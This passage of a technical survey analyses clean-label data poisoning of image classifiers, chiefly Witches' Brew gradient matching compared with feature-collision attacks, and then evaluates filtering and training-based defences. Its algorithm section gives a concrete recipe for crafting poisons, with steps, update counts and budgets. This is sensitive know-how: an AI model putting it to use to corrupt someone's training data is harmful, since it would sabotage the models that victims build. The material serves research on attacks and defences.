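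The attacker can't make the two gradients equal throughout training because, according to Geiping and colleagues, gradients vary greatly in length from one stage of training to another. The two gradients also differ in length at the surrogate's own weights. A well-trained network is confident that the target is a fish, so the label "dog" produces a large error and a long gradient. It already classifies the unaltered dogs correctly, so their gradients are short, and small changes to the pixels may not lengthen them enough.

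The attack therefore compares only directions. Write $s(\Delta,\theta)$ for the sum of the poisons' gradients. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{a(\theta)\cdot s(\Delta,\theta)}{\|a(\theta)\|\,\|s(\Delta,\theta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The attacker adds up the poisons' gradients and compares the sum with the target's gradient, so no single poison has to match the target. Bullseye Polytope similarly constrains only the average of the poisons' features.

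Geiping and colleagues tested the choice of cosine similarity by minimising the squared distance between the gradients instead, which also penalises differences in length. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 61%, with standard errors of about 6 and 10 points. Squared distance worked better than cosine similarity in versions of ResNet-18 with a base width below 16 (the standard is 64), but only cosine similarity became more successful as the network got wider.

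### The algorithm

The attack takes these steps:

1. Train a surrogate on clean data, or download a trained one, and fix its weights.
2. Choose $P$ training images that already have the adversarial label.
3. Add a random perturbation within the bound $\varepsilon$ to each image.
4. Shift and crop each poison at random, sometimes flip it, and compute $\mathcal{B}$ from the results.
5. Update the perturbations to lower $\mathcal{B}$, then clip any change larger than $\varepsilon$.
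6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been 250 updates.
7. Start again from new random perturbations, for eight runs in total, and keep the poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

The update in step 5 uses a signed version of Adam, which keeps only the sign of each component, so all pixel values move by the same amount. The attacker needs the derivative of each poison's training gradient with respect to its pixels, $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$. Koh and Liang used the same quantity, and so does MetaPoison's lookahead, but gradient matching requires it at only one set of weights.

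The random shifts, crops and flips in step 4 imitate the data augmentation that victims commonly use. A perturbation that works only when the image is in one position is useless if the victim moves the image before each training step. The algorithm resamples the altered image by differentiable interpolation, so the attacker can compute gradients through the shift to each original pixel. Geiping and colleagues found that this step is important against victims who augment their data and adds almost no computation.

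The restarts in step 7 help because $\mathcal{B}$ has many local minima and a random start may lead to a poor one. An attacker can also average $\mathcal{B}$ over several surrogates, but Geiping and colleagues left this out of their ImageNet experiments because of the compute it requires.

The attacker doesn't need clean images once the surrogate has been trained. With a 1% budget, each update goes through 1% of the dataset, so 250 updates process as many images as 2.5 epochs of training, and eight runs as many as 20. With the 0.1% budget common on ImageNet, eight runs amount to two epochs. These counts leave out the surrogate's training and the extra work of differentiating a gradient, but they are far below the roughly 8,900 epochs that Geiping and colleagues counted for MetaPoison. The attacker also doesn't need the victim's exact training set, only the images to be altered and a suitable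 surrogate.

The surrogate does not always need full training. Training it for 20 epochs could be enough with a perturbation bound of 16, but with a bound of 8, more training gave more successful poisons.

### What a feature collision matches

Feature collision exactly matches one part of the target's gradient. The comparison below is this report's own derivation, not Geiping and colleagues', though they do remark that their objective covers all the layers of the network, unlike that of Poison Frogs.

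Let $p(x)$ be the vector of probabilities that the network gives to each class, and let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 for class $y$ and 0 elsewhere. For cross-entropy loss, the last layer's gradients are

$$\nabla_b\mathcal{L} = p(x)-e_y, \qquad \nabla_W\mathcal{L} = \big(p(x)-e_y\big)\,f(x)^{\top}$$

*Quilt* (2023), a method for selecting training data when the data change over time, approximates the whole gradient with these two expressions and leaves out the earlier layers.

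Suppose a poison collides perfectly with the target, so $f(x_p)=f(x_t)$. The last layer then gives both images the same probabilities. The poison already has the adversarial label, so both expressions have the same value for the poison as for the mislabelled target. They match in length as well as direction for any $W$ and $b$.

When the feature extractor is frozen, the victim uses only the last layer's gradient. A frog image with exactly the target's features then produces the same gradient as the target labelled "frog", at every step of training. A single such poison therefore achieves the exact gradient match that Witches' Brew aims for.

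The earlier layers are different. If $\varphi$ stands for their weights, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\varphi\mathcal{L} = J(x)^{\top}\,W^{\top}\big(p(x)-e_y\big)$$

where $J(x)$ describes how the image's features change when those weights change. A collision makes $W^{\top}(p(x)-e_y)$ equal for the two images but does nothing to make $J(x_p)$ equal to $J(x_t)$, because two images can reach the same features by different routes through the network. Most of a network's weights usually lie in these earlier layers, as they did in the small AlexNet that Shafahi and colleagues attacked.

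The two-pixel network shows the difference in numbers. Its feature is $w\cdot x$ with $w=(1,1)$. Give it a last layer with a single weight $v=1$, so that the score for "airplane" is $v\,(w\cdot x)$, and let the victim train both $v$ and $w$. For an image labelled "frog", the gradient with respect to $(v, w_1, w_2)$ is

$$\sigma(v\,w\cdot x)\;\big(w\cdot x,\; v\,x_1,\; v\,x_2\big)$$

where $\sigma$ again gives the probability of "airplane". The poison $(0,2)$ and the target $(2,0)$ both have a feature of 2. Their gradients are therefore proportional to $(2,0,2)$ and $(2,2,0)$. The first entries, which belong to the last layer, are equal. The entries for the first layer are at right angles, and the cosine over the whole network is $4/8=0.5$.

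The 30% watermark changes the poison to $(0.6,\,1.4)$ and its gradient to a multiple of $(2,\,0.6,\,1.4)$, which raises the cosine to 0.73. The table also gives the cosines for a victim whose training produced $w=(1.5,\,0.5)$.

| Training image, labelled "frog" | First layer only | Whole network | Whole network, $w=(1.5,\,0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision alone, $(0,\,2)$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Collision and watermark, $(0.6,\,1.4)$ | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
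| The target itself, $(2,\,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Like MetaPoison's lookahead, gradient matching produces the watermark without the attacker having to specify it. For a poison $(x_1,x_2)$ with positive pixel values, the cosine in this network increases with the ratio $x_1/x_2$. If the attacker starts from $(0,2)$ and can change each pixel by at most 0.6, the best poison is $(0.6,\,1.4)$, which is the same image that a 30% watermark produces.

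Several different frogs work better than one because the attack matches the sum of their gradients. With one extra pixel per frog, as in the earlier three-pixel example, two watermarked frogs reach a cosine of 0.80 and fifty reach 0.88. Fifty copies of one poison would stay at 0.73, and fifty different frogs without a watermark could not exceed 0.71.

In a deep network, the attacker doesn't need a visible copy of the target. The gradient depends on the pixels in a highly nonlinear way, so a change of 8 or 16 levels per pixel can change the gradient's direction much more than the linear example suggests.

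Geiping and colleagues mention that earlier attacks might align gradients as a side effect. They cite *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), which compares the length and direction of gradients from poisons and clean images across many attacks, in search of a defence against all of them. For feature collision, the derivation above shows which part of the gradient aligns automatically.

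### When a training step helps the attacker

Geiping and colleagues support the method with Proposition 1, which gives conditions under which ordinary training lowers the adversarial loss. The proposition follows from one step of gradient descent, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the victim's whole training loss.

Assume that the gradient of the adversarial loss changes smoothly: between any two sets of weights, it changes by at most $\kappa$ times the distance between them. Then

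$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta') \;\leq\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\, a\cdot g + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\alpha^2\|g\|^2$$

The middle term is the change that a straight-line approximation predicts, and the last term limits the error of that approximation. If $\gamma$ is the angle between $a$ and $g$, then $a\cdot g = \|a\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma$, and the adversarial loss is sure to fall when

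$$\alpha\,\kappa < 2\cos\gamma\;\frac{\|a\|}{\|g\|}$$

The angle must be less than 90 degrees, and the step must be small enough that curvature doesn't undo the gain. Proposition 1 uses a constant below 1 in place of the 2, which makes its condition stricter. The printed proposition also inverts the ratio of lengths, but its proof gives the ratio shown here.

The second half of the proposition covers the whole training run. If $\cos\gamma$ stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, the gradient of the adversarial loss shrinks to zero. The victim then ends up at a stationary point of the adversarial loss, despite only trying to lower the training loss.

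This doesn't guarantee success, because the loss at a stationary point can still be high. The printed conditions set only an upper limit on step size, so steps that shrink quickly enough could stop short of a stationary point. The proposition also describes gradient descent on the whole dataset, while the victim models in the experiments were trained with random batches and momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

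There is a further gap between the proposition and the attack. The $g$ in the proposition includes the clean images, but $\mathcal{B}$ measures only the poisons' direction. If $c$ is the sum of the clean images' gradients, then $g=(s+c)/N$, and the adversarial loss can fall to first order only if

$$a\cdot s > -\,a\cdot c$$

Late in training, the clean images usually pull against the poisons, since many of them teach the network to recognise the target's true class. With a 1% budget there are 99 clean images for every poison, so the average poison has to pull more than 99 times as hard as the average clean image. This becomes feasible once the network fits the clean images well and their gradients are short. Because $\mathcal{B}$ ignores gradient lengths, a low $\mathcal{B}$ does not ensure that the poisons pull hard enough for the attack to work.

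### Alignment at other weights

As Geiping and colleagues acknowledge, the proposition's strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned through almost all of training. The attacker aligns them only at the surrogate's final weights. The victim starts from different random weights and may never come near the surrogate's. Bisberg and Rose, in *An Analysis of: Witches' Brew*, likewise read the convergence result as conditional on consistent alignment. They point out that researchers also use gradient matching to condense a large training set into a few artificial examples, but do so at a sample of different weights.

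Geiping and colleagues argue that alignment at one set of weights can carry over to others. Without a perturbation bound, the best poison would be the target itself, whose gradient matches at all weights. In support, they cite earlier work on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together and exchange gradients instead of data. That work showed that someone who sees only a gradient can sometimes reconstruct the image behind it by maximising the same cosine. Gradient matching with one poison and no bound is the same problem.

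The argument shows that alignment carries over perfectly in the extreme case, but attackers work with bounds of 8 or 16, which are far from it. The two-pixel network gives some idea of what happens in between. When the victim's weights are $(1.5,\,0.5)$, the plain collision's cosine falls from 0.50 to 0.37, while the watermarked poison's hardly changes. Geiping and colleagues also cite research on evasion attacks, where how much less effective an attack is on a different model depends on how closely the two models' gradients agree.

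Witches' Brew compares a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data with one trained on clean data, measuring the cosine similarity between the adversarial gradient and each batch's training gradient. The similarity was positive for both networks in the first phase of training. It stayed positive to the end for the poisoned network but became negative for the clean one, so ordinary training then made the clean network less and less likely to give the target the adversarial label.

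The early agreement probably has little to do with the target. A network with random weights can be confident and wrong about many images, and making it less confident lowers the loss for almost any label, including the adversarial one.

Each measurement is an average over an epoch, including batches with few or no poisons. With a 1% budget and batches of 128 images, more than a quarter of the batches contain no poison. Geiping and colleagues therefore give more weight to the sign of the cosine than to its size.

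The positive sign, however, is partly a consequence of the attack's success. To a first approximation, the adversarial loss falls by $\alpha\,a\cdot g$ at each step, and these amounts add up to its total fall over training. So any network that learns to give the target the adversarial label must have had positive alignment on balance, whichever attack was used. The measurement also shows that the alignment was positive in every epoch, but it doesn't explain why poisons made at one set of weights keep working at so many others.

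It is also unclear why gradient matching needs only one surrogate when MetaPoison needed many. Augmentation can't be the whole reason, because a single surrogate also worked without it when the victim did not augment either. One possible reason is that MetaPoison's surrogates train on the poisons while these are still being optimized, so the surrogates and poisons can adapt to each other, whereas gradient matching uses a fixed surrogate trained on clean data.

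### How far the target has to move

If the poisons work by imitating the adversarial gradient, targets that flip after a short step along that gradient should be easier to poison. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this. Starting from a network trained on clean data, with weights $\theta_c$, they found the smallest single step that gives the target the adversarial label:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta>0 : \text{the network with weights } \theta_c-\eta\,a(\theta_c) \text{ gives } x_t \text{ the label } y_{\text{adv}}\}$$

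Computing $\delta$ does not require crafting any poisons. Xu and colleagues then ran gradient matching on 100 test images from each CIFAR-10 class, with every possible adversarial label, and compared the hardest and easiest labels for each class. For ships, the average $\delta$ was 0.119 for the hardest label, where the attack succeeded 67% of the time, and 0.085 for the easiest, where it succeeded 93%. The harder label had the larger $\delta$ in eight of the ten classes.

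Horses were the clearest exception. Their easiest label had an average $\delta$ of 0.137 and their hardest only 0.106. Individual images also varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05, often larger than the difference between the two labels. So $\delta$ partly predicts how hard an attack will be, as the gradient account implies, but leaves much of the variation unexplained. This is unsurprising, because $\delta$ measures one step from the end of clean training, while the poisons act over thousands of steps from a random start.

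### Making new poisons at every step

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) studied an attacker who sees the victim's current weights and makes new poisons for every training step, and so doesn't have to rely on alignment carrying over. The poisons can be any images with any labels, and the aim is to ruin the model's overall accuracy. Few real attackers could have such access, but the experiment separates the difficulty of not knowing the weights from the difficulty of finding images with the right gradient.

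The gradients to imitate came from attacks on distributed training, where a malicious participant can send the central server any gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, far fewer than most networks have weights, so there may be no image that produces a given malicious gradient. Witches' Brew instead imitates the gradient of a real image, so an exact match exists, even if the perturbation bound rules it out.

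Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients on a small convolutional network trained from scratch. The first was meant to reverse the average gradient, and the second to turn it at a right angle to its original direction. The third, called Little is Enough, shifts the clean gradient by a multiple of its standard deviation in each coordinate. When the attacker sent these gradients directly, each reduced accuracy to about 10%, chance level for ten classes, even when only 1% of the contributions were malicious.

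Images that imitated the gradients did less damage. With stochastic gradient descent and 1% poisons in each batch, imitating Little is Enough made training diverge in three of four runs, while the other two imitations slowed it slightly at most. When the victim used Adam, none of the imitations ruined the model. With 20% poisons, the network needed 17 to 34 epochs to reach its best validation accuracy of 61% to 63%, while a clean network reached 67% in four epochs. The same gradients sent directly ruined training with Adam, so the images must not have fully reproduced them.

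The imitations also became less effective as Bouaziz and colleagues restricted the images more tightly, and were weakest when each poison had to stay close to a real image. So an attacker who knows the weights at every step still faces the second difficulty. A targeted attacker only has to change one prediction, which takes a much smaller disturbance than ruining the whole model.

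## Witches' Brew in experiments: CIFAR-10, ImageNet and defences

The attacks covered so far differ in their objectives, how many surrogates they use, how much they change the pixels and how the victim trains. Geiping and colleagues removed most of these differences in one experiment by keeping their own attack procedure and the victims' training fixed and changing only the objective that the attacker minimises.

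### The same victims with a different objective

Geiping and colleagues drew ten cases at random from CIFAR-10. Each case has a target image, an adversarial label and 500 training images (1% of the training set) that the attacker can alter. For each case and each objective, the attacker made one set of poisons on a single surrogate model, and eight victim models then trained on the poisoned data from new random weights. The victims trained for 40 epochs with random crops and flips, momentum and weight decay. The success rate for each objective is the share of its 80 victims that gave the target the adversarial label.

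Geiping and colleagues tried replacing gradient matching with either the feature-collision objective of Poison Frogs or the Bullseye objective, which brings the poisons' average features close to the target's. They also ran the complete MetaPoison method using its original code. The table gives success rates, with standard errors over the ten cases in brackets.

| Attack | Six-layer network, bound of 32 | ResNet-18, bound of 16 |
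|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% (±9.43) | 90.00% (±3.87) |
| Bullseye objective | 78.75% (±7.66) | 3.75% (±3.56) |
| Poison Frogs objective | 52.50% (±12.85) | 1.25% (±1.19) |
| MetaPoison, full method | 35.00% (±11.01), bound of 16 | 42.50% (±8.33) |

On ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded with 72 of the 80 victims, the Bullseye objective with three and feature collision with one. The three Bullseye successes must all come from a single case, because no other distribution over the ten cases gives the reported standard error. Gradient matching's lead is large enough to be clear even from only ten cases. The surrogate, budget, bound and victims' training were the same, so the objective must explain the gap.

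On the six-layer network, by contrast, feature collision worked on about half the victims, even though all of them were trained from scratch. The Bullseye objective came within 7.5 points of gradient matching, a gap smaller than either method's standard error. Collision attacks can therefore work on models trained from scratch as well as in fine-tuning, if the network is shallow and the attacker may change the pixels enough.

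The experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of the bound, because the shallow network also had the larger bound. A bound of 32 allows a complete watermark of the target at about 12% opacity, compared with about 6% for a bound of 16. Some of the collision poisons' success may therefore come from a faint copy of the target, which depends less on the victim's feature extractor than a collision does. Depth may matter too, since the features of a shallow network stay closer to the pixels. Testing collision poisons on ResNet-18 with a bound of 32 would help decide between the two explanations.

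The success of gradient matching depends on the size of the bound. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) trained ResNet-18 for 40 epochs on gradient-matched poisons and measured a success rate of 90% with a bound of 16 and 25% with a bound of 8. The two figures come from different sets of targets, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Because the comparison changed only the objective, it left out parts of the older methods. The Poison Frogs objective ran without its 30% watermark, which would have exceeded the perturbation bound, and the Bullseye objective ran with one surrogate instead of many. The results therefore compare the objectives and may understate how well the original attacks work.

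### How far to trust MetaPoison's figures

MetaPoison did worse than feature collision on the six-layer network, which is surprising for a method designed for training from scratch. But the comparison is uneven, because MetaPoison's poisons could change pixels only half as much as the others. It seemed to overfit at a bound of 32, so Geiping and colleagues reported its better result at 16. They add that the problem may lie in MetaPoison's settings, which Huang and colleagues had tuned for a bound of 8 plus recolouring.

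*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by largely the same group, reports success rates of 69.5% for MetaPoison and 90% for gradient matching against models trained from scratch. Gradient matching led in both sets of experiments, but the size of its lead depends on how the experimenters set MetaPoison up.

### Why ten cases give wide errors

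The standard errors are large because targets differ greatly in difficulty. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching on 100 images of aeroplanes with each of the nine possible adversarial labels, training eight victim models for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were near that average. In 58.67% of attacks, every victim gave the adversarial label, while 17.44% of attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time. A sample of ten cases can easily include too many or too few hard targets to be representative.

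Geiping and colleagues avoided another source of error by drawing the pairs of classes at random and tuning their method on separate cases. Earlier papers had often used a few favoured pairs, such as frogs and aeroplanes.

### What data augmentation does to the poisons

Augmenting the training data with random shifts, crops and flips can be enough to make an attack fail. Geiping and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-18 with a 1% poison budget and a perturbation bound of 16. Gradient matching succeeded every time when neither side augmented, but 32.5% of the time (with a standard error of 12 points) when only the victim did. Success rose to 91.25% when the attacker also augmented while making the poisons.

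An ensemble of eight surrogates without augmentation reached 78.75%, and Geiping and colleagues conclude that augmentation can replace such an ensemble. But the printed results list the victim models in that test as trained without augmentation. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the ensemble did worse than a single surrogate under the same conditions, and the comparison doesn't support the conclusion.

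The attacker also has to optimize for long enough. With 50 updates instead of 250, success fell from 91.25% to 40%.

A larger budget did little for a single target, with success rates of 90% at a 1% budget, 95% at 4% and 90% at 6%. With a 1% budget, success per target fell to 65% for two targets and about 36% for four, because the same 500 images had to match several unrelated gradients. Increasing the budget to 4% for four targets raised the rate only to 65%.

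### ImageNet

Whether an attack on ImageNet is possible depends on how much computation it requires. Geiping and colleagues downloaded their surrogate from a public collection, so they did not have to train an ImageNet classifier. Making the poisons took less than four GPU-hours. They estimated that MetaPoison would take 500 GPU-days, at least 3,000 times as much, though nobody ran that attack to check.

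For ImageNet, Witches' Brew again used ten random cases, such as an otter to be labelled a Labrador retriever and a burrito to be labelled a plunger, but trained only one victim per case. With a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8, the attack succeeded on eight of the ten ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch. It also worked on other common architectures with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 16.

All the poisons come from one class, so a budget of 0.05% on ImageNet covers a larger share of that class than a budget of 1% does on CIFAR-10. An average ImageNet class has about 1,280 images, so 0.05% of the dataset is about half of the class, and 0.1% is nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the dataset is a tenth of a class. An attacker on ImageNet therefore alters a large part of what the network learns about the adversarial label.

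An attacker who posts images online can't be sure that the victim will collect all of them. Geiping and colleagues therefore removed a random part of the victim's training data, clean images and poisons alike. The attack succeeded in all five runs with half the data removed and in three of five with 70% removed. When they also trained the surrogate on only part of the data, the attack succeeded in four of five runs with half removed and three of five with 70% removed. Five runs are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but they show that the attack can work without every poison reaching the victim.

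The result on a commercial service was weaker. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google Cloud AutoML, the service that Huang and colleagues had attacked, and trained five models on it. They used one target, the otter, with a 0.1% budget and a bound of 32, four times the bound in the best ResNet-18 result. "Labrador retriever" was among the five most likely labels in every run but the top label in only one, a success rate of 20% by the measure used everywhere else.

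### Filters that look for collisions

Defences also help compare the attacks, because a filter can catch only poisons with the property it tests for. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes Deep k-NN, a filter designed to catch feature collisions by comparing each image's label with those of its $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space.

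A poison's neighbours might be other poisons with the same label, since they all lie close to the same target. Peri and colleagues therefore choose $k$ larger than twice the number of poisons, so that the poisons can't form a majority in any neighbourhood. The defender can choose a large enough $k$ without knowing the exact number of poisons.

They tested the Deep k-NN filter on 16 sets of 50 watermarked poisons, made with the Poison Frogs method for end-to-end fine-tuning. Every set had succeeded against an undefended victim. With $k=5{,}000$, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and no attack succeeded. A simpler filter, which discards the images farthest from the average features of their class, found only 395 poisons and stopped half the attacks. In similar tests on small fine-tuning sets, Aghakhani and colleagues had to discard 50 images with the simpler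 filter, but only 26 with Deep k-NN, to stop polytope attacks completely.

The defenders had an advantage in these tests because the victims started from networks trained on clean data, and the filter could use those networks' features. A victim who trains from scratch on a poisoned dataset has to get features for the filter from another source.

Other filters also detect collisions easily. Geiping and colleagues (2021) attacked a frozen ResNet-18 with 500 Bullseye poisons and a bound of 16. All 20 attacks succeeded without a defence, but none did after activation clustering, which splits the images in each class into two groups by their features and discards the smaller group. Spectral signatures, which discards the images that stand out most along the main direction of variation in the features, also stopped every attack. Neither filter reduced accuracy by as much as one point.

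Deep k-NN lowered success only to 75% in the same test, probably because 500 poisons around one target can outvote the clean images there if $k$ is too small. When *SAGE* tested the same kind of attack with $k=5{,}000$, Deep k-NN stopped it completely.

### Why the same filters miss gradient-matched poisons

Gradient matching doesn't require the poisons to resemble the target in the last feature layer. The 2021 paper plots the features of a successfully attacked ResNet-18. The poisons cluster on the far side of their class from the target, but the target still crosses the decision boundary. In the corresponding plot for Bullseye Polytope, the poisons lie on top of the target.

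Filtering out images with unusual features works only slightly better than discarding images at random. Geiping and colleagues tested such a filter on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the training set poisoned. When it discarded 500 images from the poisoned class, 248 were poisons, compared with 200 expected by chance. When it discarded 1,000, 467 were poisons, compared with 400 by chance. More than 1,500 poisons remained in the training set, and 500 had been enough for the attack to reach a 90% success rate.

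This test was harder than it had to be. With a 4% budget, the 2,000 poisons made up 40% of their class, and filters of this kind assume that poisons are rare. Yang and colleagues tested filters with the more usual 1% budget and a bound of 8, on 100 sets of gradient-matched poisons:

| Defence | Success, 40 epochs | Accuracy, 40 epochs | Success, 200 epochs | Accuracy, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
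| None | 25% | 92.5% | 45% | 95.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | not run | not run |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 11% | 90.9% |

Deep k-NN helped least, as expected if the poisons aren't among the target's neighbours. The other two filters, which don't look for images near a particular target, removed much of the threat in the longer runs. The conclusion that filtering is close to guesswork therefore holds only for some filters and budgets.

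The poisons' success rate also rose from 25% to 45% when the victim models trained for longer. A defence tested on models trained for only 40 epochs may therefore look more effective than it would in a full training run.

### Most poisons may be passengers

Yang and colleagues also searched for the smallest group of poisons that was enough for an attack to succeed. For gradient matching against victims trained from scratch, this was about 8% of the 500 poisons. For Bullseye Polytope against a frozen extractor, it was about 90%.

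Witches' Brew explains the difference by what each poison has to match. With a frozen extractor, the poison has to match a feature vector with a few hundred entries, and small pixel changes can bring most images close to it. When the model is trained from scratch, the poison has to match a gradient with an entry for every weight in the network, and only a few images can be made to do so within the perturbation bound. This agrees with the derivation in the previous section, where a collision matched the last layer's gradient but did not constrain the gradients of the other layers.

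Their defence, EPIC, also relies on the observation that, during training, the gradients of the effective poisons move away from those of their class and differ from each other, because each poison starts from a different base image. After some epochs, EPIC repeatedly groups the images in each class by their gradients and discards any image that ends up in a group by itself. Against gradient matching over 200 epochs, it cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 1% and accuracy from 95.0% to 90.3%. Against Bullseye Polytope with a frozen extractor, it cut the success rate from 86% to 1% without reducing accuracy.

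When *SAGE* tested EPIC on gradient-matched poisons with a bound of 8, EPIC discarded about 19,400 of the 50,000 training images (39%) but only 58 of the 500 poisons (12%). This could fit Yang and colleagues' account, since 8% of 500 is 40 poisons and EPIC may have caught those 40. But losing two fifths of the training data could also weaken an attack in other ways, and we can't tell from the counts which happened.

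### Noise in the victim's gradients

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the model. The victim clips large gradients and adds random noise to every update, which should also weaken poisons. Against gradient matching on ResNet-18, Geiping and colleagues found that the victim had to give up over 20 percentage points of accuracy to reduce the attack's success rate below 15%. An attacker who knows the noise level can add similar noise while making the poisons, and this simple change worked well against the defence.

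They clipped the gradient of each batch as a whole, which takes less computation than clipping every example's gradient but limits a single poison less strictly. Longer training may also reduce the loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues' victim models lost 22 points of accuracy after 40 epochs but 14 after 200. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in both cases, though it used the smaller perturbation bound of 8.

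Noise was far less effective against feature collisions than against gradient matching. In the 2021 tests with a frozen ResNet-18, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 85% of the time with enough noise to reduce accuracy from 92% to 70%. The two attacks used the same poison budget and perturbation bound. A plausible explanation is that noise changes which boundary the last layer learns, but almost any boundary that classifies the poisons as labelled also gives the target at their centre that label. Gradient-matched poisons have to change many layers in a consistent direction over thousands of steps, and noise can overwhelm those small changes.

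### Training on poisons made by the defender

Adversarial training normally protects against altered test images, but the 2021 paper by Geiping and colleagues adapts it to poisoning. The defender randomly splits each training batch into pretend poisons and pretend targets, then uses five steps of gradient matching to alter the pretend poisons so that training on them would make the network mislabel the targets. The network then trains on all the images with their correct labels, so it learns to classify targets correctly despite the poisons.

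The defender can make these poisons with the network's current weights, which the real attacker never has. For a fair test, the attacker knew about the defence and trained a surrogate in the same way. Over 20 trials, the defence cut the success rate of gradient matching against models trained from scratch from 90% to 0%, and of MetaPoison from 69.5% to 10%.

A network trained only against gradient matching also resisted feature-collision attacks. With only the last layer retrained, the success rates of Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope both fell from 100% to 0%. Training against the collision attacks themselves left success rates of 15% and 10%, a difference of only two or three trials. This suggests that gradient matching and feature collision exploit some of the same weaknesses, even though their poisons lie in different places in feature space.

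In Yang and colleagues' measurements, the strongest version of the protection increased the time for 40 epochs of training from 15 minutes to almost two and a half hours and reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 88.0%. A milder version kept accuracy at 90.7% and limited the success rate of gradient matching to 1%, though the rate rose to 10% when the attacker had a bound of 16.

### Finding poisons from a few known examples

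*SAGE* instead assumes that an expert has already examined a few training images and found some of the poisons. In its main tests on CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified images: two clean ones from each class and two poisons. These are too few to train a classifier, so SAGE measures how much every other image resembles each of them.

The features for this comparison come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to give images of the same class similar feature vectors. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between training image $i$ and verified image $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if the verified image is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The score of image $i$ is

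$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

which is a weighted share of poisons among the verified images, with more weight on the most similar ones. The number $\tau$, also learned on CIFAR-100, sets how much more. SAGE discards an image if its score is at least 0.5.

The tests cover all three kinds of poison, with 500 poisons and 20 trials for each kind. They used Collision and Bullseye poisons against victims who retrained only the last layer of a network the attacker knew, and gradient-matched poisons against victims who trained a network from scratch. The results for a bound of 16 are below, with the average number of poisons found in brackets.

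| Defence | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% | 95% |
| SAGE | 0% (497) | 0% (496) | 5% (480) |
| Deep k-NN | 10% (85) | 0% (176) | 10% (39) |
| EPIC | 0% (454) | 15% (481) | 5% (60) |

SAGE discarded between 770 and 900 images in these tests, so a little under half of what it threw away was clean.

The success rates for gradient matching should be read with caution. Deep k-NN discarded only about 225 images, 39 of them poisons, yet success fell from 95% to 10% and accuracy from 94.9% to 90.1%. Removing less than half a percent of the training data can hardly lower accuracy by almost five points. Accuracy was similarly low after every other defence in this column, so the victim models were probably trained differently after filtering, which may have weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues had found that Deep k-NN barely helped.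 The number of poisons found is better evidence. As expected, Deep k-NN found far more of the Bullseye poisons than of the gradient-matched ones.

SAGE found nearly all the gradient-matched poisons, although they don't cluster around the target. They must therefore resemble each other in the features of a network that wasn't used in the attack. The perturbations probably leave a similar texture on many images, which a defender can recognise after seeing two examples but wouldn't know to look for without them.

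An attacker could respond by making the poisons less alike, though this might make them less effective. *SAGE* calls this the most basic threat to its method and leaves it for future work. In a TinyImageNet test of Bullseye poisons against networks trained from scratch, SAGE found only about half of the 250 poisons, and the attack's successes fell from six in 20 trials to two.

The defender also has to obtain the two verified poisons. With 1% of the data poisoned, someone inspecting images at random would have to look at about 200 to come across two, and then have to recognise them. *SAGE* cites a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels.

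## A common benchmark for the attacks

Most of the success rates so far come from researchers who had devised an attack or a defence and chose their own networks, images and pixel limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to compare the attacks on equal terms. They first repeated the older experiments, changing one condition at a time, then ran every attack under one fixed set of rules.

The benchmark is not fully independent, because Tom Goldstein, one of its five authors, also co-wrote the papers on Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope, MetaPoison and Witches' Brew. But the results give little reason to suspect favouritism. The older attacks from Goldstein's circle did badly, and Bullseye Polytope, which came from another group, beat the other triggerless attacks in five of the six tests. MetaPoison was not tested.

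### Repeating the original fine-tuning tests

Schwarzschild and colleagues criticise Poison Frogs for pretraining and fine-tuning on the same images. They make a similar complaint about Convex Polytope, although Zhu and colleagues, who introduced that attack, describe fine-tuning on 500 images that they had kept out of pretraining.

For each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues picked one of ten pretrained networks and drew the target, the base class and the base images at random. Poison Frogs succeeded in 92% of 100 trials, compared with the 53% to 70% that Shafahi and colleagues had reported. The difference may be partly because the victim networks retrained for twice as long.

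The table gives the success rates after each change to the original tests. Standard errors are mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points.

| Change to the original test | Poison Frogs | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Class pair from the original paper | 80% | 83% |
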